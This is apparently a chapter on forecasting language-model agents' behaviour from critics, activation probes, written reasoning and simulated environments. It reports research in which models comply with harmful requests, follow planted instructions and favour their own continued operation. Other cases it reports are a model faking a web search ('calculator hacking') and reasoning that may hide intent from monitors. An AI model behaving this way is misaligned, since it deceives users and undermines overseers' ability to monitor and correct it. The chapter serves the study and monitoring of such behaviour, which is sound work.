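A language model is a network trained to continue a text. It becomes an agent when a program connects it to tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes a command, the program runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues. Developers train such agents by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for finishing a task or giving answers that people prefer. A forecaster can look for the same parts in these agents as in the maze agents. There is often no value function to find, but much of the agent's state is readable text.

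### Context, tokens and tool calls

The state is the context, which is all the text the model receives before it writes its next token (a word or part of a word). *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) defines the state as the prompt plus the response so far, and an action as the next token. The state also includes tool results and any reasoning the model has written before its answer. The network scores every possible next token, and the program turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax at some temperature and draws one token. These scores come from an actor, so they don't estimate reward.

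A whole tool call can also count as one action. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The agent's context holds the goal, the five most recent observations and actions, the current observation and a list of available actions. The model writes a short response, and a program extracts one action from it.

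The probability of a tool call $c$ in context $x$ is a sum over every text $y$ that ends in that call:

$$\pi(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \to c}\; \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

There are far too many texts to add up, so a forecaster has to estimate the sum by running the model repeatedly and counting.

Temperature applies to individual tokens, so lowering it can make an agent's most common action less likely. Suppose a language-model agent at J starts its reasoning with "Okay" 60% of the time and "Alright" 40% of the time. After "Okay" it picks the left door with probability 0.4, and after "Alright" with probability 0.9, and otherwise it picks the right door. At temperature 1 it goes left 60% of the time (0.24 + 0.36). At temperature zero it always writes "Okay" and then always goes right.

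These agents are easier to forecast than the others in one respect. While the model is writing, each new state is the old context plus one token, so the forecaster knows the transition function exactly and can simulate a whole response by running the model. When a tool or a person replies, the next state also depends on that reply, which the forecaster doesn't know in advance.

### Training with a critic and without one

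PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, trains a critic alongside the policy. Liu and colleagues report that most researchers and engineers then discard the critic and deploy only the policy. Liu and colleagues instead used the critic to guide a tree search over tokens. One task was to continue the phrase "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one" in a positive tone. The policy's most likely next word was "bad", while the search chose "person". On tasks of this type, the search succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than sampling from the same policy. The critic contained information that the policy alone did not act on, so a forecaster who relied on the critic would have predicted "person" and been wrong about an agent that runs the policy without search.

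Gao and colleagues measured how well a critic of this kind compares actions. Their agent receives a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise, with no discount, so the critic estimates the agent's probability of success. They took 195 pairs of actions available in the same state and estimated each action's true success rate by letting the agent continue from it. The critic ordered 57% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% expected by chance. Its values for the two actions typically differed by only 0.008. In the quarter of pairs where they differed most, it ordered 71% correctly. Still, using the critic to choose actions improved the agent's performance. When the agent sampled four actions and took the one that led to the state with the highest critic value, it succeeded 70.4% of the time, compared with 56.9% when it chose by majority vote.

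Many recent agents never had a critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) calls the most common objective for training agents at scale. For each prompt, the current model writes a group of responses, and response $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

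Training then makes tokens in responses with positive scores more likely and tokens in responses with negative scores less likely. If three of eight answers are correct and earn 1, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.484, so each correct answer scores 1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that every token in a response gets the same score, including tokens in a bad step of a correct answer. The group mean is a rough estimate of the prompt's value, but GRPO doesn't store it or compute a similar estimate for the states partway through a response.

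This training also does not directly teach an agent what its tools will return. *CriticSearch* (2025), which trains an agent to use a search engine, masks out the search results and updates the agent only on the text it wrote.

A forecaster may still find a value estimate in the network's activations. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes on a small set of activations predicted success better, on average, than the confidence the model stated in words. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) trains such an estimator during reinforcement learning in place of a separate critic. But a forecaster who knows only that an agent has an 80% chance of finishing its task can't tell which command it will write next. And, as with the Sokoban agents, information that a probe can read may have no effect on the action.

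### Reward and the starting model

Someone who has no values to read can begin with the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from that model. Liu and colleagues give it as a deduction from the reward at each token, equal to $\beta$ times the logarithm of the token's new probability divided by its old one. Over whole responses, the objective becomes

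$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

and $Z$ makes the probabilities add to 1. To check this, substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective, which then equals $\beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$.

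Suppose the starting model gives one answer with probability 0.2 and another with probability 0.8, and the first answer's reward is higher by 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the first answer's weight is 0.2 × e² = 1.48 and the second's is 0.8, so the probability of the first answer rises to 1.48/(1.48 + 0.8), or about 0.65.

| Penalty β | Probability of the first answer at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 |
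| 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 |

At $\beta = 1$ the model still prefers the other answer, although someone predicting from the reward alone would expect the first answer every time. The formula multiplies the odds between two answers by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in their rewards, so an answer that was rare before training can stay rare. If the first answer had started at a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.2, the same training at $\beta = 0.5$ would raise it only to about 0.007.

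A trained model may not reach this optimum. Training stops after a limited number of updates, and both PPO and GRPO remove the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction in one round. With a limit of 20%, going from 0.2 to 0.65 takes about seven rounds, even if the probability rises by the full 20% each time. The model can also learn only from answers it produces, and an answer with probability 0.001 appears in fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight. Finally, as with policy churn, training on one prompt changes the model's probabilities on others.

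GRPO also changes the objective. According to the formula, doubling all rewards should raise the first answer's probability from 0.65 to 0.93. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which also doubles, so the scores stay the same. To choose between these predictions, a forecaster needs to know the algorithm as well as the rewards and $\beta$. The rewards may also come from an imperfect source. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, a language model estimates the score research code would earn, and the agent learns from that estimate instead of running the code. The formula should then use the estimated score.

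The optimum roughly indicates the direction and size of a change. Anyone with access to the model can estimate its actual probabilities better by sampling from it.

### Predicting behaviour partway through the reasoning

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often many sentences long, before it answers or calls a tool. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (June 2026), Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues tried to predict the outcome from the network's activations during that reasoning. They used four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Qwen3-14B, gpt-oss-20b and QwQ-32B.

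Each of the six tests had two possible outcomes. Three used multiple-choice questions to measure whether the model chose a smaller reward sooner, its own continued operation, or personal wealth. The other three used free-form answers to measure whether it complied with a harmful request, followed an instruction planted in its input, or sided with a person whom most readers of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong.

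They first sampled ten responses to each prompt. Depending on the model and the test, the behaviour occurred in some responses but not others for between 23% and 88% of prompts. They then cut each response off after every sentence, had the model finish it several times from there, usually ten, and recorded how often the behaviour occurred. This is the simulation method from the Sokoban experiments, but it needs no world model because the agent is only writing. Small changes in wording can affect the outcome. In one example, a model complied with a harmful request 70% of the time when its response began with "Okay, so I need to" and 40% of the time when it began with "Alright, so I need to".

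Resampling at every sentence takes too much compute during normal use, so Kortukov and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict these probabilities from the activations at the end of each sentence. They trained it on 100 prompts per test and evaluated it on 100 others.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average error in probability, multiple-choice tests | about 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Average error in probability, free-form tests | typically 0.1 to 0.2 |
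| Correct about which outcome was more likely | 64% to 91% |
| Combinations of model and test where that figure was above 70% | 20 of 24 |

In every combination, the probe's probability estimates were better than both random guesses and always predicting the average for the test. Some of the remaining error comes from using ten completions to estimate the true probability. When the true probability is 0.5, that estimate is off by 0.12 on average, so even a perfect forecast would appear to miss by that much.

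These baselines are weak. Some prompts lead to refusal almost every time, and a probe could beat the average by detecting those prompts without using any information from the reasoning. A second experiment makes that explanation less likely. Kortukov and colleagues had each model generate ten versions of its next sentence, scored them with a slightly more complex probe, and kept the version with the highest or lowest predicted probability. For the smallest model, this raised the share of short-sighted choices from 46% to 89% or lowered it to 5%. All ten versions continue the same text, so the probe must have responded to differences that arose during the reasoning. Neither experiment compared the probe with a careful reader of the same unfinished text, so they don't establish how much information the activations add to the text.

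The probe's training data also matters. A probe trained only on final answers, where the behaviour has already appeared, was much worse at predicting it from early reasoning. The difference shrank toward the end of the reasoning and disappeared in the answer. A detector that recognises misbehaviour in finished text may therefore give little warning.

### Written reasoning

Reading the chain of thought is the cheapest forecast of all, and it works only if what the model writes is connected with what it does. In the prompts that always gave the same outcome, Kortukov and colleagues suggest that the model had effectively settled its course before it started to reason, and that the reasoning can be seen as a rationalisation. A forecaster doesn't need the reasoning in those cases, because the prompt is enough. (Ten identical outcomes are not proof of certainty. A behaviour with a probability of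 0.95 gives ten in a row 60% of the time.)

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested how much reading a model's reasoning helps to estimate how often it will misbehave. They had new models answer prompts from a public collection of chats, and a second model graded the responses. They then compared the rates of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving a user about a tool, with the rates later observed in ChatGPT. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.5 when the grader could read the reasoning and 3.1 when it couldn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because the grader saw completed responses, the test measures how much reasoning helps the grader recognise misbehaviour, which is easier than predicting it.

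Williams and colleagues warn that future models may write reasoning that is harder to read, leave out key steps or learn to hide their intent. Researchers call how well a reader can detect these problems *monitorability*, and in September 2026 OpenAI said that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. A forecasting method that depends on written reasoning needs to be rechecked for each new model.

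### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In their main experiment, Williams and colleagues took about 1.3 million conversations with deployed models from OpenAI's records, cut each off after a message from the user, and had the next model write the reply. They used the share of replies that showed a given kind of misbehaviour to forecast its rate after that model's release. This method predicts a rate over many users instead of one agent's next action, and the policy is known exactly. The forecast can be wrong only if the contexts differ from those the new model will encounter, or if the grader makes mistakes.

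Across 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction of the change right 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Williams and colleagues attribute this to many rates having changed little and to a fixed bias in their method that mainly distorts the forecasts for those rates.

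The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer again in its own past conversations. The rates should have matched because the model and conversations were the same, but the largest errors remained. These errors came from differences between the test setup and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

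Such differences are hard to avoid when agents use tools, since an unreleased model can't be allowed to act on live systems. For coding agents inside OpenAI, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to simulate the tools' responses while GPT-5.5 acted. A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, then had to pick the real continuation from a pair in which the other was simulated. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time with the basic simulator. When the simulator had a copy of the code, past tool responses, the original conversation and read-only access to network services, the error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A judge based on the same model as the simulator may miss the simulator's mistakes, so a different judge could pick correctly more often.

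### Language models as simulated surroundings

A *language world model* predicts what a tool or website will return. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains one for seven kinds of environments, including command lines, search engines, phones and web pages. Such a model does the same job as the world model in the Sokoban simulations, but its predictions are text.

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how well such simulations remain accurate over whole tasks. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on recorded interactions in several text environments, then ran seven agents inside it and replayed the agents' actions in the real environment. The last column shows the success rate of the replays divided by the agents' ordinary success rate.

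| Environment | Next observation exactly right | Success in reality | Success in simulation | Success when replayed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science tasks) | 98.6% | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (adventure games) | 70.6% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

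If errors were independent, a simulator that is right 79% of the time would get ten steps in a row right only 9% of the time. WebShop's ratio of 0.67 is much higher because many errors don't matter, such as a wrong price for a product the agent ignores. In the 70.6% figure for TextWorld, a correct description in different words also counts as a mistake.

Other errors stay hidden for a while. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) points out that deleting a file can change a computer's state without producing informative output. A simulator that loses track of the deletion will look accurate until the agent tries to open the file.

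Observations are hardest to predict when they reveal something new. In ALFWorld, the world model trained by Gao and colleagues predicted the observation exactly in 99.7% of cases where it followed from what the agent had already seen, but in only 26% of cases where it revealed new objects. Li and colleagues gave their ALFWorld model a full description of the starting state, including what was inside closed drawers, which probably explains much of its near-perfect score. In the shop, the hidden information is the contents of the catalogue. When Li and colleagues started the simulation with real search results, the ratio for one agent, GPT-4o, rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

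A simulator may also work better for one agent than for another. Li and colleagues trained theirs on recordings of GPT-4o, and weaker agents took actions that those recordings rarely contained. GPT-4o-mini's ratio in WebShop was only 0.16. In a smaller experiment in SciWorld, training the simulator on recordings of four agents raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81.

Agreement is lower where outcomes depend on long computations. *MLE-World* (2026) predicts the output of machine-learning programs without running them. Its predictions of the terminal output agreed with real runs 59.4% of the time when the model had limited information, and 62.8% when it also received details of the data, the available libraries and the time budget. The predictions were right more often when the model's confidence was higher, so a forecaster can use that confidence to decide when to run the program.

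### Matching success rates and matching actions

A simulation can match an agent's real success rate exactly and still be wrong about which tasks the agent completes. *Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a case close to this. The agent Qwen3-32B completed 33 of 200 shopping tasks in the real environment and 38 in simulation. When its simulated actions were replayed in the real environment, they completed 29 tasks. Only 15 of those were among the 33 it had originally completed there, and the other 14 were tasks it had failed.

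An agent can complete a task in both the real and the predicted environment without taking the same actions in each, because different sequences of actions can lead to the same purchase. For a strict match, the agent must be as likely to take each action after the predicted observation as after the real one, given the same history.

Developers often can't read the probabilities that a commercial model gives to its actions, so Huang and colleagues use a second, open model. They measure how much the predicted observation changes the probability the open model gives to the recorded next action.

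Text similarity is a poor substitute for this test. They edited WebShop pages by removing either the product that the agent was about to click or some products that it didn't need. A measure of word overlap scored the first edit at 0.96 and the second at 0.80, so losing the target counted as the smaller error. Their own measure gave 0.10 and 0.76. When they trained a simulator on their measure, the share of real successes that survived replay rose from 76% to 84% for GPT-4o and from 34.5% to 48.3% for Qwen3-8B, but only from 73% to 74% for GPT-5. The share of observations predicted word for word stayed at about 79%.

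The worst overestimates were for weak agents. In TextWorld, the very small model Qwen3-0.6B completed none of 200 tasks in the real environment but 85 in the ordinary simulator, which seems to have left out obstacles that would have stopped it. In the simulator trained with the new method, it completed 19. Both simulators ranked a larger set of agents in roughly the right order, so a developer who only wanted to know which agent was better would have had little reason to notice the overestimates.

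Huang and colleagues ran everything at temperature zero. An agent that samples its tokens can act differently in two real runs of the same task. If it completes a task half the time, even a perfect simulation will match the outcome of a real run only half the time, so the fair baseline for a simulation is how often two real runs match each other.
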